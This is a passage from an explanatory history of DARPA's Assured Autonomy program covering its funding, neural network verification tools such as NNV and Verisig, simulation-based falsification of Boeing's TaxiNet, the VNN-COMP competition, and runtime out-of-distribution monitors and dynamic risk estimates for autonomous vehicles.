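A state dimension is one of the numbers needed to describe what a machine is doing. A rigid aircraft has twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. With only ten values per dimension, going from 20 dimensions to 100 raises the number of combinations from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰, a problem known as state-space explosion. The target was conceivable only because verification tools avoid checking combinations one by one. But 100 dimensions is still far fewer than a camera image has, since even a grayscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 1,024 numbers. Much would depend on what counted as a component of "high" complexity, which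 Neema's slide did not define.

Overhead is the extra computing that monitoring requires, as a share of what the system normally uses. If a vehicle's ordinary software takes up 60 percent of its processor, monitors with 50 percent overhead would bring the total to 90 percent, while 10 percent overhead would bring it to 66 percent. The early figure of 50 percent would be tolerable on a test vehicle, but a small drone may not have that much spare capacity.

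The target for physical trials was the boldest: a thousandth of 10,000 to 100,000 trials, or between 10 and 100. The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for failure-free miles also applies to failure-free trials. With 95 percent confidence, 10,000 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 0.03 percent, while 100 rule out only rates above about 3 percent, and ten only rates above 26 percent. The rest of the confidence would have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors, which is what the program was betting on. The starting figure is less solid, because Neema gave no source for 10,000 to 100,000 trials and DARPA wrote a day later that physical testing alone would take millions.

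These targets all measure size or resource use. They do not measure how often a monitor misses a real danger or raises a false alarm, or whether an assurance case that reports 99 percent confidence is right 99 percent of the time. A team could have met every target with monitors that tracked the wrong thing. Letting applicants choose their own measures was sensible for such varied research, but it made it harder to compare teams' results. The program therefore began with a shared problem but only partial agreement on how to measure progress.

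### Rules that made teams work together

The program started in May 2018 and had three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months. Each phase would end in a demonstration on the platforms, so the researchers could not put off combining their work until the end of the program.

The platform teams set the challenge problems. Applicants in the other areas had to include an example problem in their proposals as a placeholder until the real ones arrived. They also had to describe the interfaces that would let other people's tools connect to theirs, and plan to use their technology on one platform, with an option for a second. Neema expected to have two platforms, to show that the methods were not tied to one kind of vehicle.

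A company that DARPA chose to supply a platform could not work in the other three areas, even as a subcontractor. Neema gives no reason in his slides, but the rule was probably meant to keep companies from evaluating their own methods. Under the rule, platform companies had to rely on outsiders for the assurance technology, so they had to provide models, simulators and challenge problems that outsiders could use.

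Those problems had to be unclassified and unrestricted, and the platforms' sensors, computers and software had to be unclassified too. This made it much easier for university groups to take part and publish. Neema also asked for associate contractor agreements, under which companies with separate government contracts agree to share information. DARPA promised publicly available tools for commercial as well as military use, and later pointed users to a website for them.

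These rules increased the teams' need for a shared vocabulary, and they help explain why DARPA's terms could spread without anyone deciding they were the best available.

### The teams and the money

Among the first to announce an award was a verification group at Imperial College London, on March 1, 2018. SAIL (2018), as the group now calls itself, described the project's goal as technology for the continual assurance of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, which is DARPA's own wording. In the United States, the Air Force Research Laboratory handled several of the contracts for DARPA:

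- HRL Laboratories, in Malibu, received $9.96 million in May 2018 for work on evidence, monitoring and dynamic assurance cases, according to HigherGov's *FA875018C0092*, a record in a database of government contracts. The project therefore covered all the areas except the platforms.
- Vanderbilt University received $7.20 million in April 2018 for design tools and reusable software to support vehicles in operation, as HigherGov's *FA875018C0089* records.
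- Rockwell Collins, an aviation electronics company, received $7.78 million for "high-assurance autonomy software". AFCEA's *Air Force Research Laboratory Examining Autonomous Cyber Systems*, a notice from a military communications association, does not mention DARPA. But it lists the contract beside Vanderbilt's, with the same completion date, and DARPA later named Collins Aerospace, the company's successor, among its teams.

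All three contract notices list 34 offers, presumably the total for the whole solicitation. That is a lot for a two-month call, but it doesn't show how many applicants had worked on the problem before funding was available.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists three evaluation teams, each with one vehicle. That was one more vehicle than Neema had expected, and none was a surface ship. Boeing provided an aircraft and worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the contractor SGT. The Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center worked with HRL on a military off-road vehicle. Northrop Grumman worked with Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania on an undersea vehicle. The software company Galois also had a project in the program. In *Assured Learning*, Galois describes the project as a safety and verification framework for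 learning-enabled cyber-physical systems.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), part of its budget request to Congress, lists $15.70 million for the program in fiscal year 2018, which began in October 2017, and $17.52 million in 2019. DARPA requested $25.55 million for 2020, which would bring the three-year total to $58.8 million if Congress granted the request in full. The program was about as large as DARPA's better-known Explainable Artificial Intelligence program, which aimed to build systems that can give reasons for their conclusions. That program had $17.45 million in 2018 and $18.83 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $26.05 million for it for 2020.

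This is a large sum for a university research group, and more than enough to change what people call their work. Vanderbilt put DARPA's adjective into the name of its project, *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*. DARPA paid for the work that Imperial, Galois and Vanderbilt described, so their use of its terms shows that the vocabulary had reached universities and companies, but not that anyone would have chosen it without the money.

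DARPA's funding also continued past the end of Neema's schedule. The HRL and Vanderbilt contracts were due to end in spring 2022, but according to HigherGov, HRL's ran until September 2024 and grew by 27 percent, to as much as $12.6 million. Vanderbilt's ran until August 2024 and grew by 38 percent, to $9.9 million, about a tenth of it from federal COVID-19 emergency funds. A 2023 paper from either group that uses the program's name may therefore be work that DARPA was still paying for.

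## 2018–2022: verifying components that learn

DARPA wanted evidence that engineers could produce before a machine went into service, and the strongest such evidence is a proof. During the program, Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania built tools that prove properties of neural networks and of the machines they control. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, searched simulations for failures instead. Researchers had started on both approaches before DARPA made its first awards in 2018.

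### What a verifier has to show

A trained network is a function *f* that turns a list of numbers *x* into an output *f*(*x*). To verify it, an engineer chooses a set *X* of inputs and a set *S* of safe outputs, and asks a tool called a verifier to prove that

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *S*.

The verifier may find a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in *X* with an unsafe output. Often it finds neither before time runs out.

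The standard test case is a set of 45 networks called ACAS Xu, which advise an aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the situation and produces five outputs, the smallest of which determines the advice. A typical property is that the network never gives certain advice when the five inputs are within specified ranges.

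These networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *z* and outputs max(0, *z*), so it passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If an engineer knew which units were outputting zero, the network would reduce to one linear formula, which would be easy to check. But which units output zero depends on the input, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

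Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a set of test networks that shows how hard verification can be. He started from random logic puzzles, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for a list of variables satisfies every condition in a formula. Manino turned each puzzle into a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, built so that an allowed input can push the output up to 1 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no solver can do that.

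### A network with two units

A very small network is enough to show how verifiers work. Let the input *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

This is the size of *x* without its sign, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* ≤ 1.5.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value that each quantity can take. ReLU(*x*) lies in [0, 1], and so does ReLU(−*x*), so their sum lies in [0, 2]. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails even though the property is true. The calculation includes the case where both units output 1, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

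Splitting the inputs at *x* = 0 fixes this. For *x* in [−1, 0], the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs a value in [0, 1], so *y* is in [0, 1]. For *x* in [0, 1], the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs a value in [0, 1], so *y* is again in [0, 1]. Every input falls in one of the two halves, so *y* ≤ 1.5 always holds. Verifiers automate this method, which is called "branch and bound". They calculate a bound on the output and, wherever the bound is too loose, split the problem and try again.

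The computation needed grows quickly as more inputs are split. Cutting each of five inputs into ten parts makes 100,000 boxes, which a computer can handle. An ordinary color image for a vision network has about 150,000 inputs, and cutting even 300 of them in half gives the same 2³⁰⁰ cases as before.

A better bound can make splitting unnecessary. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Using that line for both units gives

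*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1.

The *x* cancels, which completes the proof in one step. This works because each unit's bound is still a formula in *x*, so both units must use the same value of *x*. The best current verifiers use graphics processors to calculate lines like this for every unit in a network, and split only where the lines are still too loose.

Vanderbilt's tool NNV (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) also tracks how quantities depend on each other. It passes a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer, usually as a "star set", which is defined by a center, some directions, and linear limits on how far a point can move along them. When some inputs in a set make a unit pass its number on and others make it output zero, NNV can either split the set in two and process both parts, which is exact, or enclose the result in one larger set, which is faster but less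 precise.

On one property of all 45 ACAS Xu networks, NNV's exact method took 1,371 seconds on a desktop computer. It proved 42 networks safe and found counterexamples for the other three. The looser method took 52 seconds, proved 29 safe and left 16 undecided. Reluplex, a tool other researchers published in 2017, took 28,454 seconds, while ReluVal, another existing tool, settled all 45 in 416 seconds. For the slowest network, NNV apparently followed 70,631 pieces, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. Trained networks seem much easier to verify than Manino's puzzles.

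### Putting the network in the loop

A proof about a neural network alone does not establish how the vehicle it controls will behave, because each command moves the vehicle and so changes the state the network receives next. Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible initial states and calculates, for each step, a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the period analyzed.

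Any overestimate in one step becomes part of the starting set for the next. For example, suppose a machine at position *x* receives the command *u* = −*x*/2 from its controller and moves to *x* + *u*. Its position halves at every step, so a machine that starts anywhere in [−1, 1] is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. Interval arithmetic treats position and command as independent, so it puts *u* in [−0.5, 0.5] and the next position in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps the interval runs from −58 to 58, which is correct but too wide to be useful.

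Star sets avoid this by writing the position and the command in terms of the same variable. If *x* is α, then *u* is −α/2 and their sum is α/2, so the set shrinks as it should. Tran and colleagues say this is why NNV's error doesn't explode for machines with linear equations. Most real machines have nonlinear equations, so NNV has to approximate their motion as well.

The example was adaptive cruise control. A neural network with five layers of 20 ReLU units set the following car's acceleration ten times a second. The six state variables were the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The lead car, about 60 meters ahead, braked suddenly, and for five seconds the gap had to stay above 10 meters plus the distance the following car covered in 1.4 seconds. At the starting speed of about 30 m/s, the minimum gap was a little over 52 meters.

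Tran and colleagues divided the lead car's possible starting speeds into six bands between 24 and 30 m/s. With linear equations for the cars, NNV proved the system safe in the three bands above 27 m/s, taking just under 10 seconds for each, and found violations in the other three. A violation means that the gap between the cars was shorter than required, not that they collided. Tran and colleagues then added a small friction term, which is 0.09 at 30 m/s, compared with a braking term of 10. NNV found violations in all six bands, taking between 278 and 372 seconds for each. Tran and colleagues called the result surprising and pointed out that the network had been trained on data from the linear model. The three safety proofs were correct for the linear model but did not hold for the slightly more realistic one, a limit that Neema had acknowledged for proofs about ordinary brakes.

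### Penn's detour through differential equations

The Penn tool dealt with a different kind of network. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, looked at networks whose units use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), instead of the ReLU. Their idea was to treat each unit as if it were a small physical process. Define *g*(*t*) = σ(*tz*). Then *g* starts at 1/2 when *t* = 0, changes according to

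d*g*/d*t* = *z* · *g* · (1 − *g*),

and arrives at exactly σ(*z*) when *t* = 1. Engineers already had software, such as a program called Flow\*, that calculates where a physical process described by such equations can end up. Verisig turns each layer of the network into one stage of a process and joins these stages to the equations of the machine, so that Flow\* can analyze both together.

Ivanov and colleagues first tried this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The car has two state variables, position and speed, and the controller had two hidden layers of 16 units. Researchers normally call the exercise solved if the car scores at least 90 points on average over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that it would score at least 90 from every starting position. To keep the error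 small, they cut the starting range into 13 slices. Verisig proved the property for 12 of them in 8 to 24 minutes each, or about three hours in all. The proof failed for the leftmost slice, and a simulation from its far end scored 88, a shortfall that an average over 100 trials could easily have hidden.

Their second case was a quadrotor drone with six state variables. Verisig proved that a network-controlled drone starting anywhere in a square 10 centimeters wide stays within 32 centimeters of its planned path, which is close enough to miss the obstacles. The proof took seven and a half hours and used 16 slices, which divided only two of the six dimensions. Cutting each of the six into four parts would make 4,096 slices and, at the same average of 28 minutes per slice, take 80 days on one computer. Neema's illustrative target for the end of the program was 100 dimensions.

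Later tools improved on these. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) cites a second version of Verisig that uses a refined approximation, and a Penn case study of a racing car with a neural network controller. It also cites joint reports on closed-loop tools for 2019, 2020 and 2021. Vanderbilt and Penn researchers co-wrote two of these reports, so the teams were comparing methods as well as sharing a sponsor.

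Only the Berkeley study of an aircraft names the Assured Autonomy program. Ivanov and colleagues at Penn thank DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory for contract FA8750-18-C-0090 but don't name a program. That contract was almost certainly part of Assured Autonomy, because the numbers of Vanderbilt's and HRL's contracts under the program end in 0089 and 0092. The NNV preprint lists no sponsor. The evidence linking it to the program is Vanderbilt's participation in the program and the preprint's title, which includes DARPA's phrase "learning-enabled cyber-physical systems".

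### Searching for failures

NNV and Verisig largely cannot verify that aircraft, because it steered by camera and the possible images are as hard to specify as they were for the automatic brake. An engineer can, however, list the conditions that produce the images, such as the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's position, and use a simulator to generate them.

Berkeley's two tools, Scenic and VerifAI, work together to search for failures in simulation. Scenic is a programming language in which an engineer describes a range of situations and how likely each should be. VerifAI picks situations from that range, runs each in a simulator and measures how close the system came to breaking a rule. It can choose situations at random, spread them evenly, or use earlier results to move toward conditions that cause failures. Researchers call this kind of search falsification. It can show that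 a system is unsafe, but the system may still be unsafe if the search finds no failures.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied both tools in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. Boeing had developed the system, TaxiNet, for the DARPA program. A camera on the right wing faces forward, and a neural network estimates from each image the aircraft's distance from the runway's centerline and the angle at which it is pointing. A hand-written controller then steers the aircraft. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without saying which images it had been trained on, so they didn't know where its gaps were likely to be.

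Boeing's rule was that the aircraft must always stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. If *c*(*t*) is its distance from the line at time *t*, in meters, the margin for a whole run is

ρ = the smallest value of 1.5 − *c*(*t*) during the run.

A positive ρ means the aircraft satisfied the rule, and a ρ of −2 means it strayed 2 meters too far. For most tests, the researchers let the aircraft start up to 8 meters off the line and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. They relaxed the rule for these tests, requiring the aircraft to get within 1.5 meters of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

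The simulations covered more than 4,000 runs between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., with six types of cloud and varying rain. TaxiNet met the relaxed rule in only 55.2 percent of them, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 percent of all runs.

Plotting ρ against each condition revealed several causes of poor performance. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 meters along, where a crossing runway interrupts the painted lines. Performance was also poor on bright, cloudless afternoons but good at noon, which was harder to explain. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared. They also reran the failures using the true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the rule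 every time, so the steering controller had not caused the failures.

The researchers then retrained the network on simulated images, using training sets of the same size as the original:

| Training images | Runs that met the relaxed rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

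Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but even the network trained with extra images of the crossing typically strayed several meters there, and it did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. When the researchers took the network trained on random conditions and trained it further with additional pictures of the crossing, its success rate fell from 82 to 73 percent.

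None of these percentages is an estimate of how often TaxiNet would fail at an airport, because the tests deliberately included difficult starts and gave dawn the same weight as noon. The tests also somewhat favored the retrained network, because its new training images came from the same simulator and range of conditions. The results therefore don't show how it would perform with real cameras or on a different runway. Fremont and colleagues said that a 14 percent failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and described TaxiNet as a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

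Knowing that the network fails when the aircraft's shadow is in view is more useful than the percentages, because engineers then know what to fix and a monitor can watch for the shadow. A proof about tiny changes to pixels wouldn't have uncovered this failure. In January 2020, DARPA described the aircraft team's technologies, including VerifAI, as "provably enhancing system safety" in a report that also covers a live aircraft exercise. That description is too strong for VerifAI, because the TaxiNet study contains measurements and no proof of safety. Neema said in the same report that the next phase would work on scaling the tools up and covering more hazards.

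The group also published *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which takes the approach from simulation to the real world. The abstract for *Towards Verified AI-Based Autonomy*, a June 2026 talk at the Netys conference, features Scenic and VerifAI, with case studies on ground and air vehicles. The abstract's term for the subject is "Verified AI", which Berkeley researchers were using in 2016, before DARPA's program existed. The group continued to use the tools after the program ended, but kept its own name for the work.

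### A competition every year

Researchers who write network verifiers started the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, in 2020. The organizers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, using common file formats. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, either a proof or a valid counterexample, and none if it reaches no answer. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

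The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems (94 percent). Vibecheck, which a Stony Brook University team wrote in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108, and NNV came fifth with 1,991.

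Verification tools have become faster on ACAS Xu. When researchers first checked its properties, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Because the problems are the same, the gain comes from better tools and, in part, faster hardware.

The competition has also exposed mistakes in the verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and 955 for a newcomer, Agate, whose author blames a late bug for many of them. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run the network, so a result very close to the limit can differ from one piece of software to another. The organizers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check. An engineer who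 uses a verifier's answer in an assurance case needs something like this, because the answer itself needs evidence.

VNN-COMP has a common set of problems and scoring, which the DARPA program's targets lacked. It also has independent support. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing in 2026, and the tools came from Germany, France, Britain, Australia, India and the United States. The organizers' research funders include the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, the German Research Foundation and DARPA's later program on neuro-symbolic learning.

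Network verification passes two of the tests for a lasting field, because it has a shared measure and several funders. It is less clear whether this counts in favor of assured autonomy, since the participants call their subject neural network verification. The program did contribute people and tools. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt, a co-author of the NNV paper, helped write the competition's reports in 2021 and 2026. But Reluplex and the ACAS Xu problems came before DARPA's awards, so the competition could probably have started without the program. NNV has also moved beyond vehicles. Its latest version, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present in *NNV3*, can also check whether a network's decisions are fair.

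### Small networks and small changes

A skeptic could still object that the proofs cover small networks and show little about whether a machine sees correctly. The competition's own problems are good evidence for this. Its object detector is a version of the well-known YOLO design with a much smaller core and images only 52 pixels wide. Its vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

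Most of the image problems concern local robustness. The engineer takes one image, allows every pixel to change slightly, and asks for a proof that the network's answer stays the same. For the vision transformers, the allowed change is 1/255 of the full brightness range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. A shadow on a runway changes thousands of pixels by far more than that, so a network could pass this test on every training image and still lose the centerline in shadow. The proof also doesn't cover images that nobody chose to test.

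Networks can also be verified against larger changes, but they are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report on networks trained to be easy to verify, using small color pictures of ten kinds of object. With changes of up to 2/255, one such network classified 84 percent of test images correctly, and the verifier could guarantee correct answers for 66 percent. With changes of up to 8/255, the same type of network classified 57 percent correctly, with guarantees for 35 percent. Both sets of results are probably too low for a safety-critical task such as controlling a brake.

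One reply from people who work on verification is that size alone is no longer the obstacle. The competition includes VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, though only 18 problems use it, and some of those allow only one pixel to change. The difficulty of a proof often depends on how much the input can vary, and a real camera's input varies a great deal.

A stronger reply is that many useful networks don't take images as input. ACAS Xu has five inputs. Some of the control problems in the competition have two to six state variables, and the proof has to cover every state within the machine's limits instead of a small neighborhood around one example. Collins Aerospace, which took part in the DARPA program, contributed networks that use sensor readings to predict how long an aircraft part will last, and seven tools solved all 62 problems involving those networks. For networks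 like these, verification can provide much the same evidence as the proof for the manual brake's controller.

Researchers have tried to describe camera images indirectly. They train a second network, a generator, to produce realistic images from a few numbers, and then verify the generator and the vision network as one, so that the inputs are those few numbers instead of thousands of pixels. One set of problems in the competition combines a generator with a controller for a taxiing aircraft. The inputs are the aircraft's offset, its angle and two numbers for the surroundings. In another set, the generator produces an image of a car at a chosen distance, and the verifier has to prove that the network's estimate of the distance is nearly right. The two best tools settled 20 of those 21 problems.

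This comes close to the limit on error in the estimated gap that the automatic brake needed. But each proof covers only a small range of distances and images that the generator can produce, at most 64 pixels wide. If the generator never learned to produce fog, the proof doesn't cover fog, so a proof about a camera network is still only conditional evidence. The objection is therefore right about cameras, at least so far, but much weaker for controllers that work from a few reliable measurements.

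## 2018–2022: monitoring in operation and the vehicle demonstrations

DARPA's teams also had to build monitors that check conditional evidence during operation, and safe responses for when a check fails. For cameras, the monitors mainly had to check whether the images still resembled the training images. Researchers call inputs that do not resemble the training data "out-of-distribution" inputs.

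### From a score to an alarm

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020), a paper from Vanderbilt, adapts a statistical method called conformal anomaly detection to run fast enough for a vehicle's camera. The engineer trains the monitor on one set of ordinary images and reserves another as the calibration set. The monitor gives each calibration image a nonconformity score, which is higher the more the image differs from the training images. In operation, it scores each new image the same way and checks how that score ranks among the calibration scores.

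Suppose the calibration set has 99 images and a new image scores higher than all of them. Its p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (99 + 1) = 1/100.

The extra 1 on the top and bottom counts the new image itself. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the highest score, so an ordinary image gets a p-value of 1/100 one time in a hundred. An image with 49 calibration scores at or above its own gets 50/100, which is not unusual. An engineer who sets the alarm at 1/100 accepts false alarms on about 1 percent of ordinary images.

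Cai and Koutsoukos leave the new image out of the count, which would give a p-value of 0/99 here. They had 2,040 calibration images, so the difference was small. But a p-value of zero sets off an alarm at any threshold, even though an ordinary image can be the strangest of a hundred by chance.

They tried two scoring methods. In the first, a neural network called an autoencoder compresses an image into 1,024 numbers, then rebuilds it from them. The score is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images, which should be larger for unfamiliar images because the network learned only from the training images. In the second, a network learns to map all the training images close to a single point, and the score is a new image's squared distance from that point.

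False alarms on 1 percent of images would be far too many for a car. At 20 images a second, the rate in their main test, that means one every five seconds. The monitor therefore looks for a run of small p-values. It combines them in a running total called a martingale, which in a simplified version starts at 1 and is multiplied by

1 / (2√*p*)

for each p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. One value of 0.01 followed by nine of 0.5 leaves the total at about 0.2, whereas ten values of 0.01 in a row bring it to almost 10 million. For ordinary images, whose p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is exactly 1, as in a fair bet. (Cai and Koutsoukos average over a whole family of such multipliers.)

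The distance detector takes its p-values from the latest 5 to 20 images. The autoencoder produces 5 to 20 slightly different versions of a single image, and a second counter adds up the results over time.

### The braking test

The main test ran an emergency braking system, much like Neema's second brake, in the CARLA driving simulator. A car traveling at 90 to 100 kilometers per hour approached a stopped car about 100 meters ahead. One network estimated the distance from camera images, and another chose the braking force. The training images showed rain between 0 and 20 on the simulator's 100-point scale, and in those conditions the distance estimate was off by about half a meter on average. In one run with heavier rain, which changed only the images and did not make the road slippery, the error grew to almost 11 meters and the car crashed.

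Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 simulations. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 of them and exceeded it in 92. These are four of the twelve settings they tried:

| Detector | False alarms | Missed | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 5 versions, lower threshold | 2 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.90 s |
| Autoencoder, 5 versions, higher threshold | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.99 s |
| Distance, 20 images, lower threshold | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.60 s |
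| Distance, 20 images, higher threshold | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 s |

At its starting speed, the car would travel 15 to 28 meters during these delays. The gradual increase in rain makes that distance less serious than it sounds. The delays began when the rain passed 20, and it could not have risen above 30 within the next second.

The absence of false alarms in 108 runs of ordinary driving is weaker evidence than it looks. If the other runs lasted about as long as the 7-second run that Cai and Koutsoukos describe, they total roughly 13 minutes. With 95 percent confidence, that rules out only false-alarm rates above about one every four minutes. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for thresholds that would keep the average delay under 25 images, and they report no separate runs to test the thresholds they chose. They stopped each simulation at the alarm, so the test did not establish whether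 the car could have avoided the crash.

### What a p-value does not guarantee

An image with a p-value of 1/100 may be far less than 99 percent likely to be strange. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows something new, such as thick fog. About 100 of the other 9,999 will also get a p-value of 1/100 or lower, so an alarm at that level has only about a 1 percent chance of being due to the fog.

The statistical guarantee covers only false alarms, not misses. If the autoencoder reconstructs foggy images well, they get ordinary scores and trigger no alarm. The guarantee also assumes that the images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Consecutive frames from a moving car are not exchangeable, since each looks much like the last. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this for the distance detector and argue that, over a short enough window, consecutive frames differ mainly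 by random noise.

An image can be strange without being dangerous, which is a larger problem for a car. In a second test, attackers painted black lines on the simulated road to mislead a network that steered directly from camera images. The monitors detected the attack in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69, so the alarm would have stopped it unnecessarily in the other 36. A speed-limit sign also lowered the p-values in one ordinary run, because the autoencoder could not reconstruct it accurately. This kind of monitor will also not detect mistakes the network makes on familiar images.

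Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists evaluations of the method beyond cars, on airport images and on an autonomous underwater vehicle. These match two of DARPA's three vehicles.

### One hazard in a dynamic assurance case

Whether a car should slow down, stop or carry on after an alarm depends on the dynamic assurance case. In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), also at Vanderbilt, built a working version of the part of such a case that deals with hazards.

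They started from bow-tie diagrams, which safety engineers use to show how an ordinary event can become an accident. On the left are the threats, in the middle is the moment when control of the hazard is lost (the "top event"), and on the right are the consequences. Barriers along the way can stop the sequence. For a simulated car that might hit something on the road, the diagram contained:

- two threats, a pedestrian crossing and another vehicle in the car's path;
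- a first barrier for each threat, which is the neural network that drives the car slowing it down in time;
- the top event, in which the car is approaching the obstruction too fast;
- a final barrier, an emergency brake that uses radar;
- the consequence, a collision.

The collision rate is the rate of threats multiplied by the chance that the network fails to slow the car and by the chance that the emergency brake fails. Hartsell and colleagues let both chances depend on current conditions. The network's chance of failure depends on seven readings, which come from a blur detector and a covered-lens detector for each of three cameras and from an assurance monitor similar to Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder. The brake's chance of failure depends on the rain, which makes the radar noisier, and on whether the radar is working at all.

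With invented numbers, suppose that pedestrians and vehicles together get in the way once every two minutes. On a clear day the network fails to slow down in time in 2 percent of cases and the brake fails in 5 percent. The collision rate is

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per minute,

or one collision in about 33 hours. Then mud covers the left camera and heavy rain begins. The network now fails in 20 percent of cases and so does the brake, which gives

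0.5 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.02 per minute,

or one collision every 50 minutes. The chance of a collision within the next minute is 1 − *e*^(−0.02), about 2 percent. If the assurance case has a claim that the rate stays below 0.005 per minute, the claim held on the clear day and no longer does. Software marks it as invalid, and the car carries out its contingency plan. Hartsell and colleagues suggest stopping the car or, for an underwater vehicle, coming to the surface.

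The 20 percent would come from simulation. The researchers ran 300 simulations in which another vehicle was the only threat, while camera faults and weather varied. Suppose the left camera was covered in 98 of them and the car got too close too fast in 19 of those 98. The estimated chance of failure is then (19 + 1)/(98 + 2), or 20 percent. Adding 1 to the failures and 2 to the total keeps the estimate above zero when a small sample contains no failures.

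This is very close to the part of Neema's plan in which design teams work out the conditions and monitors supply the readings. It also avoids some of the problems with raw alarms, because an unfamiliar image matters only as much as similar readings mattered in simulation.

### Were the risk estimates right?

Hartsell and colleagues compared the estimated collision rate with actual collisions in 608 simulated runs of one minute each. The car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. The estimates rose and fell with the actual collisions, but in the most dangerous conditions they exceeded one a minute and were too high.

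For comparison, they also used a single rate of 0.829 for every run. The comparison favored this fixed rate, because nobody could have known it in advance. The changing estimates still fitted better, with a log likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. Over all 608 runs, this is very strong statistical evidence that the estimates carry some information. For a typical run, however, they gave the actual outcome only about 5 percent more probability than the fixed rate did.

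The calculation also assumes that barriers fail independently once the listed conditions are known. If mud coats both the cameras and the radar, and no monitor checks the radar for mud, the real risk is higher than the estimate. The software received the simulator's weather settings directly, whereas a real car would have to measure the weather. A car that crashes almost every minute gives researchers plenty of failures to learn from, but Hartsell and colleagues said that random simulations of a car that hardly ever crashes would seldom produce the rare combinations that matter. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), a follow-up that uses the same tool, addresses which scenes to simulate.

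There is least evidence for the last step, in which the vehicle acts on the estimate. Hartsell and colleagues report no runs in which a high estimate stopped the car and prevented a collision, and their list of future work includes using the estimates to trigger contingency plans. In their underwater example, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 0.25 after a thruster's efficiency fell to 60 percent, then dropped to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its other thrusters. A separate network that detects faulty thrusters, rather than the risk estimate, triggered the redistribution.

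### Losing sight of an obstacle

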